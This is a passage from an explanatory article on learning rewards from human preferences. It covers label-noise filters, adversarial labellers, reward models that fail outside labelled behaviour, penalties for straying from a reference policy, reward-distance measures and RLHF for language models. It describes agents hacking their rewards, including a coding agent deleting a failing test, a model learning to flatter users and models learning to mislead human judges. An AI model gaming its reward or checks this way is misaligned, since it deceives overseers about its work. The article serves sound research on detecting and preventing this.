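RIME adds a margin to this value because the policy keeps producing new behaviour, and even correct labels for it can have a high loss. The margin is a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, and the multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold in this example would fall from 3.2 to 2.2.

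Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks with a scripted teacher that flipped up to 30% of its labels. The table shows averages over five flip rates, with ten runs at each.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | Return | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | Return | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | Return | 209 | 416 |
| Arm pressing a button | Success | 50% | 86% |
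| Arm sweeping an object into a hole | Success | 19% | 52% |
| Arm hammering a nail | Success | 26% | 42% |

The filter reduces the need for extra labels but doesn't remove it. On the button task, RIME with 10,000 labels succeeded 99.9% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, 92% at 20% and 39% at 30%. Doubling the number of labels raised success at the 30% flip rate to 80%. Removing any of the method's three parts lowered that figure, to 65% without the initial training of the reward model, 51% without the reversals and 35% without the lower threshold.

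A simpler rule, which gradually worked up to dropping the 30% of labels with the highest loss, did almost as well on the button task and the four-legged robot, but worse on the other two tasks in that comparison. It also had the advantage of a cut-off that matched the actual flip rate, which nobody would know in practice.

The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. With 100 labels, RIME trained the robot to do several in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted an expert-written reward function for the backflip, and Cheng and colleagues count these labels as errors. But that function came from the 2017 work, where it produced a less elegant flip than human labels did. As with the Adroit pen labels, some of the labels counted as errors may reflect a different idea of good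 performance.

RIME's rule is risky for correcting a reward because it treats labels that strongly contradict the reward model as probably wrong. A person who objects to reward hacking produces such labels. In the small race, the proxy gave the finishing boat 6 points and the circling boat 10, so the label preferring the finishing boat had a loss of 4.02. RIME would ignore this label with the thresholds above. In the full race, the returns were 10 and 30, so a label preferring racing would have a loss of about 20. RIME would reverse that label and train the reward model to favour circling.

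Cheng and colleagues designed the method for rewards learned from scratch, where the model is less likely to start with such a confident mistake. But the same problem could occur later in training if the agent finds behaviour that the model strongly overrates.

### Errors that a filter misses

RIME's main tests used random flips. In January 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with errors that depend on the clips. They used flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting, and chose which labels to reverse in several ways:

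- **Similar clips.** The teacher is more likely to err when two clips resemble each other. The researchers measured this either directly or after a neural network had compressed each clip into a shorter description.
- **Different forces.** The teacher is more likely to err when the robot uses much more force in one clip than in the other, which can make its movements look unstable.
- **Close predictions.** The teacher errs on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most similar returns. These pairs change as the model learns.
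- **Combinations.** The teacher errs on pairs for which the predictions are close and the clips are also similar, or differ in force.

The effects varied a great deal between tasks. The table shows final returns at a flip rate of 30% for two of them.

| Which labels the teacher reverses | Running: RIME | Running: PEBBLE | Walking: RIME | Walking: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 473 | 466 | 363 | 535 |
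| Similar clips (measured directly) | 381 | 399 | 517 | 361 |
| Different forces | 440 | 307 | 625 | 209 |
| Close predictions | 182 | 322 | 498 | 280 |
| Close predictions and similar clips | 295 | 514 | 369 | 391 |

On the running task, RIME did worst when the wrong labels were on pairs of clips with nearly equal predicted returns. At a flip rate of 40%, it learned almost nothing, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, still reached a return of 188. RIME failed because it uses the loss to recognise wrong labels. When the model predicts nearly equal returns, it gives each clip a probability of about 0.5, so the loss is about 0.7 whichever clip the teacher chooses, and wrong labels pass the filter along with correct ones.

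Wrong labels that pass the filter do disproportionate harm because they fall on pairs where the reward model's predictions are still uncertain. Once enough of them have led the model to predict the wrong preference, the filter may discard later correct labels for contradicting that prediction. PEBBLE keeps those correct labels, so they can still outweigh the wrong ones.

Errors on similar clips were often less harmful when the researchers measured similarity directly, probably because similar clips tend to have similar returns. Reversing the label on such a pair has little important effect on the reward. Errors on clips with different forces may be easier to filter because they follow a pattern that RIME can detect.

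Li and colleagues also tested SURF and RUNE, another method without a filter, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain. SURF often did worst, plausibly because its pseudo-labels multiply the teacher's mistakes. Li and colleagues report that at least one of the other three methods beat RIME in 94% of settings on the running task, 63% on the two-legged walking task and 56% on the four-legged one.

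These figures overstate how badly filtering did. If the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. The shares are also lower when calculated from the final returns in the paper's tables, at 81%, 50% and 28%. When errors depended on the clips, RIME finished ahead of PEBBLE in 10 of 28 settings on the running task, 20 of 28 on the two-legged robot, 24 of 28 on the four-legged robot, and most settings with a robot arm. Filtering often still helps, but it can fail badly, and a good result with random flips doesn't show when it will.

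Knowing what kind of mistake people make would help. When Li and colleagues told the algorithm that the teacher confused similar clips, it could train on only the pairs least likely to be mislabeled, and it did better than RIME in the walking task. At high flip rates, discarding even half of the labels was worthwhile. But a designer would first need to find out which comparisons people get wrong.

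### Mistakes made by language models

The same study used vision-language models as teachers to see where they make mistakes. The researchers asked three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which of two images was closer to the goal. In CartPole, where the goal was a vertical pole, the models chose wrongly in 46%, 7% and 0.8% of pairs. In a task where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, they were wrong in 46%, 36% and 30%.

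The smallest model was therefore only slightly more accurate than chance on CartPole. Even so, the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, where 0 would be best, while an agent trained on labels with the same share of random flips reached −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs where the poles leaned at almost the same angle, so its labels on clearly different pairs were mostly correct. This makes error rate alone a poor measure of how useful a labeller is.

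By contrast, labels from the two larger models led to worse returns than random flips at the same rates (−158 against −22 and −46 against −23), although each result comes from a single run.

In the ball task, no agent learned to score. Many of the labelling model's mistakes again involved similar images, but some were more serious. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but the model judged it to be out of view. If a labeller regularly overlooks success, the reward model will learn to penalise success.

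### A written reward as a safeguard

Reward repair can limit how much wrong labels change the reward without having to find them, as filtering must. Cao and colleagues tested this with their residual method, which adds a small learned correction to an existing reward. A scripted teacher labelled clips of a robot arm pressing a button and made mistakes at a fixed rate. They compared their method with MRN, which learns the whole reward from labels.

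| Reward | Final success with 10% mistakes | Final success with 15% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned entirely from labels (MRN) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior plus correction | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 prior plus correction | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations plus correction | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The hand-written prior rewards the arm for approaching the button, and wrong labels can't change that directly. They affect only the correction, which must stay between −1 and 1 on every step. The prior learned from demonstrations gave less protection against wrong labels, and it had also done worse with small batches of labels.

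MRN's collapse at a 10% error rate is not typical of methods that learn the whole reward. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE reached 93% success on the same task with 10% of labels flipped, but it used 10,000 labels. Cao and colleagues used only 100 labels in another test of MRN on the button task. If they also used 100 here, raising the error rate from 10% to 15% added about five wrong labels.

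Cao and colleagues also tested a teacher that chose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model. PEBBLE, the comparison method, reached 72% success, and the residual versions reached 87% to 99%. This teacher's errors are milder because they fall mainly on closely matched pairs.

Wrong labels would do more harm if the prior encouraged reward hacking, because the correct labels would then have to overcome the prior's influence. A strong prior helps preserve its useful parts when labels are wrong, but it also makes its faults harder to correct.

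### Unreliable and adversarial labellers

When several people give labels, the algorithm can also use the knowledge of who gave which. Someone who answers carelessly will be unreliable on many pairs, and someone who wants to sabotage the system may reverse every answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose TriTrust, which learns a trust value α for each labeller together with a shared reward:

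P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R̂(A) − R̂(B)]))

Suppose clip A's predicted return is 2 points higher than clip B's. A labeller with α = 1 chooses A with probability 0.88. With α = 0 the probability is 0.5, so the labels have no influence on the reward. With α = −1 it is 0.12, so a label for B is evidence that A is better. Once the algorithm has identified an adversary who always lies, that adversary's labels are therefore as informative as an honest labeller's.

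Training starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every labeller, so the reward first moves in the direction most labellers favour. As the predicted differences grow, trust rises for labellers who agree with them, shrinks towards zero for those who answer at random, and turns negative for those who consistently disagree.

The labels alone don't show which labellers are honest, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same. If one labeller always contradicts three others, the data fit equally well whether the one is lying or the three are. TriTrust resolves this by treating the majority as honest.

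In 200 simulations with three reliable labellers and one adversary, the method always found the correct direction. With one reliable labeller and three adversaries, it never did. When the reward started with large random values, the method found the correct direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable labellers and one adversary.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with labels from three reliable scripted teachers and one that tended to prefer the worse clip. Each teacher labelled different pairs, so the algorithm couldn't compare teachers' labels for the same pair. On the sweeping task, TriTrust reached about 85% success, RIME about half that and PEBBLE almost none. When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, all the methods learned and the differences between them were smaller.

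In a test with five teachers and 500 labels, replacing a teacher who answered at random with an adversarial one raised the average return from 263 to 533, because a consistent adversary's labels contain information that random labels lack. Adversaries who lie only some of the time are harder to use. In the simulations, TriTrust reduced their influence but did not reverse their answers.

Siding with the majority is dangerous when the majority has missed something. Suppose three people judge the boat race by the points on the screen and prefer the circling boat, while a fourth notices that it never finishes. TriTrust would give the fourth person negative trust and count each objection as evidence for circling. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views in this way. A few comparisons whose answers the designer has already checked would be a better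 basis for deciding whom to trust. A single trust value also can't describe someone who judges steering well but overlooks collisions.

Some attackers reverse only the labels that will do the most damage. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse an adversary who sees each correct label and can reverse at most C of them. In each of T rounds, the learner compares one new run with a fixed reference run. As in the earlier theorems, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the aim is a high average return and the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, cumulative regret is at most roughly proportional to

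d√T + dC

The first term is the usual loss from learning, and the second is the loss the attack adds. If C stays fixed, the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows. But if the adversary can reverse a constant share of the labels, such as 10%, C grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Random flips, by contrast, average out with enough labels.

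Wrong labels do more harm when the aim is to avoid rare disasters. If the learner is judged on the worst 5% of its runs, the first term becomes about 4.5 times as large and the second 20 times as large, because an adversary can concentrate on the labels that affect those runs.

The algorithm limits the damage from wrong labels by giving less weight to comparisons that involve combinations of features it has seldom seen. A single wrong label has the most influence on these comparisons because few other labels offset it. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently reduced regret. However, it also gives the first honest objection to a new kind of behaviour less weight than a routine label on familiar behaviour.

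## What happens when labels cover too little of the agent's behaviour?

A reward model can be wrong even when every label is right. Labels determine the reward only for behaviour that resembles the clips people saw, and the model has to extrapolate to everything else. Some of its estimates will be too high. Training moves the agent towards the highest predicted rewards, so the agent tends to end up with behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, and often nobody has labelled any behaviour like it.

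### Right about old behaviour, wrong about new behaviour

Suppose that at every step a boat can sail slowly, sail fast or turn back to circle. Its old policy turned back in 1% of steps and divided the rest equally between slow and fast sailing. A reward model trained on clips of this policy has the right rewards for sailing but badly overrates turning back:

| Step | Share of old behaviour | True reward | Predicted reward |
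|---|---|---|---|
| Sail slowly | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sail fast | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Turn back | 1% | 0 | 2 |

On the old behaviour, this model's average error is only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points per step, and it misranks about 2% of random pairs of steps, those that compare a turn with sailing. But a policy trained on this model will turn back at every step. The model predicts that this policy will earn 2 points per step, but it actually earns 0, less than the old policy's 0.74.

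More labels of the same kind may not help. Among 500 random pairs, about ten would include a turn, and a network can fit the other 490 while getting those ten wrong. If the old policy had turned back only once in 100,000 steps, 500 pairs would probably include no turns.

If the model's average error on the old behaviour is ε, and the new policy takes no kind of step more than C times as often as the old one did, then the average error on the new behaviour is at most C × ε. In the example, C is 100 and the error grows from 0.02 to 2, the most this bound allows.

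The return lost by training on the model instead of the true reward splits into three parts:

true(best) − true(new) = [true(best) − predicted(best)] + [predicted(best) − predicted(new)] + [predicted(new) − true(new)]

Here "best" is the policy with the highest true return and "new" is the policy with the highest predicted return. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher predicted return than the new one. The other two are at most ε multiplied by the value of C for each policy, so

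loss ≤ (C for the best policy + C for the new policy) × ε

In the example, the brackets are 0, −1 and 2, and the boat loses 1 point per step compared with always sailing fast.

Low error on old behaviour therefore guarantees a small loss only if that behaviour includes everything the best policy and the new policy do, and if the error is small compared with how often the old policy did those things. If the rarest kind of step makes up a share p of the old behaviour, C can be as high as 1/p, which may be a few thousand in a small grid world. In a video game or on a robot, most possible situations never occur in the data, so C has no limit and even perfect accuracy on the old behaviour doesn't guarantee a small loss.

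Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the steps some existing policy takes, but may differ from it by any amount elsewhere. In the highway task that PBRR also used, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. People hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the data don't show that blocking the ramp also raises the average speed.

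### Agents trained on frozen reward models

Two early experiments tested what happens when training continues after the labels stop. In the first, in 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected all their scripted labels at the start, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This led to endless volleys in Pong.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the failure to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changed after the labelling. In Pong, for example, an untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won ones. A model trained on those clips can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good, and it then gives the highest reward to an agent that keeps a volley going forever.

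In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs, which had received labels throughout 50 million steps of training, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

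These reward models had fitted their labels reasonably well, but they matched the game's score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. Ibarz and colleagues think this imprecise timing made some games exploitable. For example, if a model gives the reward for collecting a key while the character is still approaching it, an agent could repeatedly approach and retreat without picking up the key.

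Spreading labels over a whole training run doesn't make the final reward model safe for another agent, because the labels cover how one agent behaved during its training, and a new agent may behave differently.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

Some of a reward model's mistakes outside the labelled behaviour are systematic. If a feature usually accompanies good behaviour in the clips, the model may reward the feature itself. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). For each arm, they recorded 324 runs of a skilled policy with various amounts of random movement added. A scripted teacher compared every possible pair of runs, giving 52,326 labels per task. The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs from 60 other runs.

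| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% | Folds its arm and spins |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% | Moves the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% | Turns the end of its arm in circles |

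The feeding robot went wrong because most recorded runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The correct rule rewards a smaller distance from the mouth in either direction. But the rule "a smaller x is better" ranks positions of 10, 5 and 0 in the same order. The two rules differ only when x is negative, where the wrong rule keeps raising the reward as the spoon moves further behind the person's head.

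In the reaching task, the arm happened to move slightly faster in the recorded states with high reward, so the model learned a small bonus for speed. This did little harm within the recordings. But the arm can spin far faster than it did in any recorded run, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, as long as the folded arm wasn't spinning.

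Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the model had learned the wrong rule for the spoon's position, which is a relevant input. For the scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more labels, larger networks and fewer irrelevant inputs without success. Performance improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

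A reward model can also rely on accompanying features when it lacks the information that people used to label the behaviour. When Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the feeding robot and its reward model, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the same information hidden, a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot could do the task without seeing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn what the labels were based on.

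### A good agent with a bad reward

An agent can also perform well even though its reward model is unfit for training other agents. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a simulated cheetah-like robot from 2,000 scripted comparisons, then froze the reward model and trained new robots on it. They kept the number of labels fixed but varied how long the original robot trained between batches of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps.

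Longer training improved the original robots but made the new ones worse. In the runs with 8 million steps, the original robot became competent early, so most of the labelled clips showed good running. The runs with 1 million steps produced a wider mixture of good and bad clips. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips from the longer runs contain too little information about how to get from bad running to good. The original robot no longer needed this information once it could run well, but new robots need it because they start out incompetent.

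This pattern is fairly solid for this task because it came from ten reward models per setting and five new robots for each model. It didn't appear in a small grid world, where longer training didn't significantly harm new agents. Such a failure may not matter to someone who only needs the trained policy, but it matters if the reward is supposed to define the task, for example because a designer wants to reuse it with a better algorithm or a different robot.

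### Why performance can fall as labels are added

More labels should improve the reward, but the policy trained on it can still get worse, as it often did with the alternatives to PBRR. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy.

Suppose a reward model predicts a return of 10 for racing and 9.9 for circling, so the boat races. A new batch of labels, mostly about how the boat takes corners, happens to raise the prediction for circling to 10.1. The model is about as accurate as before, but the next boat circles from start to finish. People then reject the circling and performance recovers, until some other overrated behaviour has the highest predicted return.

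The way the researchers refitted the rewards could produce such shifts. In every round, they restarted each method's reward network or correction term from new random values and fitted it to all the labels collected so far. The fitted reward will be similar each time for behaviour with many labels, but elsewhere it depends partly on the starting values, so the reward for unlabelled behaviour can change even if none of the new labels concern it.

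The agent that stayed at one tomato after 1,800 labels had a more systematic fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it as confusing a means (entering squares with tomatoes) with an end (watering all of them). This is the same kind of mistake as the feeding robot's. More labels from runs where the means and the end occur together would only have strengthened it.

Tien and colleagues also saw performance fall with more data. As the number of labels in the reaching task rose from 780 to 52,326, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 94% to 97%, but the average true return fell from −13 to −43. The success rate rose slightly, from 4% to 10%. More labels again seemed to hurt performance when the scripted teacher made occasional mistakes, although the share of wrong labels stayed just below 3%.

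### Fresh labels and several reward models

The most direct remedy is to keep labelling the agent's current behaviour during training. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but it recovered because annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

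Adding new labels doesn't always fix the policy. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added labels in 50 rounds. In each round, the scripted teacher compared ten runs of the latest policy with one another and with all the original runs. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward model had a very low error on held-out pairs. They briefly updated the existing model and policy in each round instead of retraining them, which may have preserved the early mistake.

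The agent also has to misbehave before anyone can label the misbehaviour. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a feeding robot shouldn't have to put a spoon behind someone's head before it can learn not to.

Another remedy is to average the predictions of several reward models, as the 2017 system did. Suppose five models all predict about 1 point for a familiar state, but predict 8, −3, 0, 1 and −1 for an unfamiliar one. An agent trained on the first model alone would seek out the unfamiliar state. The average prediction for that state is 1 point, about the same as for the familiar one, so an agent trained on the average would have little reason to prefer it.

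McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned its reward by staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the labels hardly covered it. When new agents were trained on a single reward model, some did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When they were trained on the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with one model or five, so the difference showed only when new agents were trained.

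Averaging works when the models make different mistakes. Five models trained on runs that all approach the mouth from the front could easily learn the same wrong rule about the spoon. In the reward repair experiments, the method that learned the whole reward from preferences used five reward models, and its performance was still unstable.

### Staying close to a reference policy

If a reward is reliable only near familiar behaviour, a designer can penalise the agent for leaving it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much this protects. In their setting, the reference policy is the existing policy on whose behaviour the predicted and true rewards have a correlation of r. For any new policy,

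true gain ≥ (1/r) × [predicted gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding reward on the reference policy's steps. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new behaviour has moved:

χ² = average over the new policy's steps of (share under the new policy / share under the reference policy) − 1

The χ² divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is 0 if they behave identically. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

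In the boat example, with the old policy as the reference, r is 0.73. The theorem gives these values for two new policies:

| New policy | χ² | Predicted gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sail fast | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Always turn back | 99 | 4.45 | 6.82 | −3.25 | −2.86 |

Without the penalty, turning back looks five times as good as sailing fast. Adding the penalty ranks sailing fast first, and the theorem then guarantees that sailing fast improves on the old policy.

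The penalty applies to both the situations the agent reaches and the actions it chooses. Penalising only changes in actions is easier, and developers of language models commonly do so, but small changes in actions can add up. A boat with a 1% chance of turning back at each step has an 87% chance of turning back at least once in 200 steps. In the insulin task, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee like the one above.

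The form of the penalty also matters. The usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a step's new and old frequency, so a step that has become 100 times as common counts for about 4.6. Under the χ² divergence, the same step counts for about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate these ratios because they can't be calculated directly in a large task. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's steps from the reference policy's. The higher the probability it assigns to a step coming from the new policy, the more the algorithm subtracts from that step's reward. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, so the penalty is updated as the policy changes.

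The table shows the median true reward over five runs on the four tasks that PBRR also used, with the best version of each type of penalty. The traffic and insulin results are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
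| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on situations prevented reward hacking in all four tasks without any preference labels. But the researchers chose its strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do. The strength suggested by the theorem depends on r, and measuring r also requires some knowledge of the true reward.

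Tien and colleagues had earlier tried a similar discriminator-based penalty, but it made their robot perform worse. They trained the discriminator only once, so the agent could exploit its mistakes as well as the reward model's. The later method may have worked because it retrained the discriminator alongside the policy.

Such a penalty also can't take the agent far beyond a poor reference policy. In the pandemic task, it closed only about a fifth of the performance gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that with a mediocre reference policy, a strong penalty keeps the agent mediocre, while a weak one allows it to exploit the reward again. They gave the penalised method an advantage by choosing its settings with the true reward, and PBRR still did better. For methods that combined labels with a penalty, replacing the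 reference policy with the latest trained policy in each round didn't help much. If the best behaviour is far from any recorded behaviour, someone has to correct the reward itself.

### Testing a corrected reward

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on labels held back from training. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this shows only that the model is accurate on behaviour like that in the test set, and that optimising the reward changes the agent's behaviour. Tien and colleagues found models with 99.5% accuracy that led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

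A better test set includes runs of the policy trained on the corrected reward. Some pairs should compare that policy with an older one, since two runs of the same exploit may look equally bad. In the boat example, the model ranks about 98% of pairs of old steps correctly, but it misranks 99% of pairs that match a step from the new policy with one from the old. A couple of dozen labels on these mixed pairs would expose the problem, if they were kept out of training.

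Comparing a trained policy with a known good one also helps to show whether a fault lies in the reward or the training. If people prefer the good policy but the reward model scores the trained one higher, the reward is wrong. If the reward model also scores the good policy higher, the reward may be fine and the training has failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues found examples of both. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45 points and a competent arm 3. On a running task with their largest data set, it gave the trained robot 191 points and a competent one 816, so they attributed the trained robot's poor running to the training algorithm.

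Retraining from scratch tests whether the reward works for new agents that don't share the history of the one that helped produce it. The designer freezes the reward, trains several new agents with different random seeds, and has people judge the results. McKinney and colleagues argue that this should be a standard test, because the original agent's performance can completely hide a failure. The test requires extra training and human judging, and Skalse and colleagues note that it is hard to tell a bad reward from bad training.

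The new agents should also train for longer than anyone plans to train the real one. PBRR's repaired reward for the insulin task passed the retraining test but failed this longer one. The predicted return doesn't reveal such a failure, because in the Atari experiments it kept rising as the game score fell. People therefore need to compare runs from different points in training. If they stop preferring the later runs while the predicted return still rises, the agent has probably begun to exploit the reward.

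Researchers who know the true reward, as in a simulator, can also compare it with the learned reward without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show how much behaviour would change. Doubling every reward creates a large difference but leaves the best policy unchanged. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

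*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance that avoids these problems, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form, so that rewards differing only by a potential-based term become identical. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

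The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a small distance limits the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other, but only if the coverage distribution adequately includes the behaviour of the best policies for both rewards.

That condition is easy to violate. In one of Tien and colleagues' comparisons, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the behaviour used for training (EPIC distance 0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the agents trained on these rewards (0.71 against 0.60). A researcher who measured distance only on the training behaviour would have picked the wrong network. A larger EPIC distance is not always harmful, however. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid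 worlds, the distance grew as the original agent trained for longer, but new agents learned just as well.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take into account how the environment responds to actions. One version replaces each reward by

average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the return that some fixed policy would collect from state s under R. This removes potential-based terms, along with any differences between outcomes that average out. STARC then divides the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

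Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. They also show that EPIC has neither bound under their definition of the loss. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. Calculating the distance also requires knowing or estimating how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC doesn't need.

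Outside a simulator, a designer has no true reward to compare the learned one with. The designer could still train two reward models on separate halves of the labels and measure the distance between them, including on the new policy's behaviour. A large distance would show that at least one model is wrong, but a small distance would be weaker evidence that both are right, because models trained on similar clips can share a mistake.

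## Does the method carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the finished answer is the trajectory. An AI agent built on a language model can also run programs, search the web or edit files. Its trajectory consists of these tool calls, their results and whatever the model wrote in between. People compare two answers to the same prompt, or two attempts at the same task, and a reward model learns from their choices. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

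The Bradley-Terry model also applies to language models. The predicted return is replaced by R(x, y), the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

### What differs from robots and games

The 2017 system's reward model scored every step, whereas a reward model for language usually gives one score to the whole answer. This avoids a problem seen in the boat race, where adding a constant to every step's reward favours longer runs. A constant added to every answer's score raises them all equally, so the same answer still scores highest.

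A single score also makes credit assignment harder. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls, and one of them deletes a test that the agent's program would have failed. If a person rejects the run because of the deletion, the label counts against all 200 calls.

A language model can already write sensible answers before anyone compares them, so training starts from a much better policy than it does with an untrained robot, which moves more or less at random. The reward model usually starts as a language model too, with a new output layer for the score. The labels therefore mostly select among things that both networks can already represent.

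Because the starting model is good, developers penalise the trained model for moving away from it:

total reward = R(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. The policy that maximises the average total reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R / β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

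Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 1% of its answers and gives plain advice in the other 99%. The reward model wrongly scores flattery at 3 and plain advice at 1. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy flatters the user 7% of the time, and with β = 0.25, 97% of the time. A strong penalty limits the damage from the wrong score, but only new labels can correct the score.

### Renewing the reward model

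Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much new labels help. They ran four rounds of the following steps:

1. The latest model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A labeller picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on the labels.
4. A language model trains on the new reward model.

After a single round, long training pushed the language model's true score below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the researchers updated the reward model and restarted the language model from its original state each round, the true score stayed positive even at that divergence. The KL penalty can't explain this, because β was only 0.0001, which made the penalty at a divergence of 200 just 0.02 points. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small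 gap between predicted and true scores remained after the fourth.

Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest ones, the approach Christiano and colleagues had used on Atari. It also worked better than averaging the reward models from different rounds, though the difference was smaller with larger reward models.

Restarting the language model also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit the reward didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Tien and colleagues saw a similar failure when they kept updating the same robot policy with new labels.

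The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the language model and at most 160 million in the reward models. The labeller was a scripted teacher, a larger reward model whose scores also defined success, so it could recognise every exploit that the evaluation counted. People can miss exploits, and their labels can only correct the faults they notice.

### Answers that people can't check

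In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when faults are hard to notice. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions from each task, before and after RLHF.

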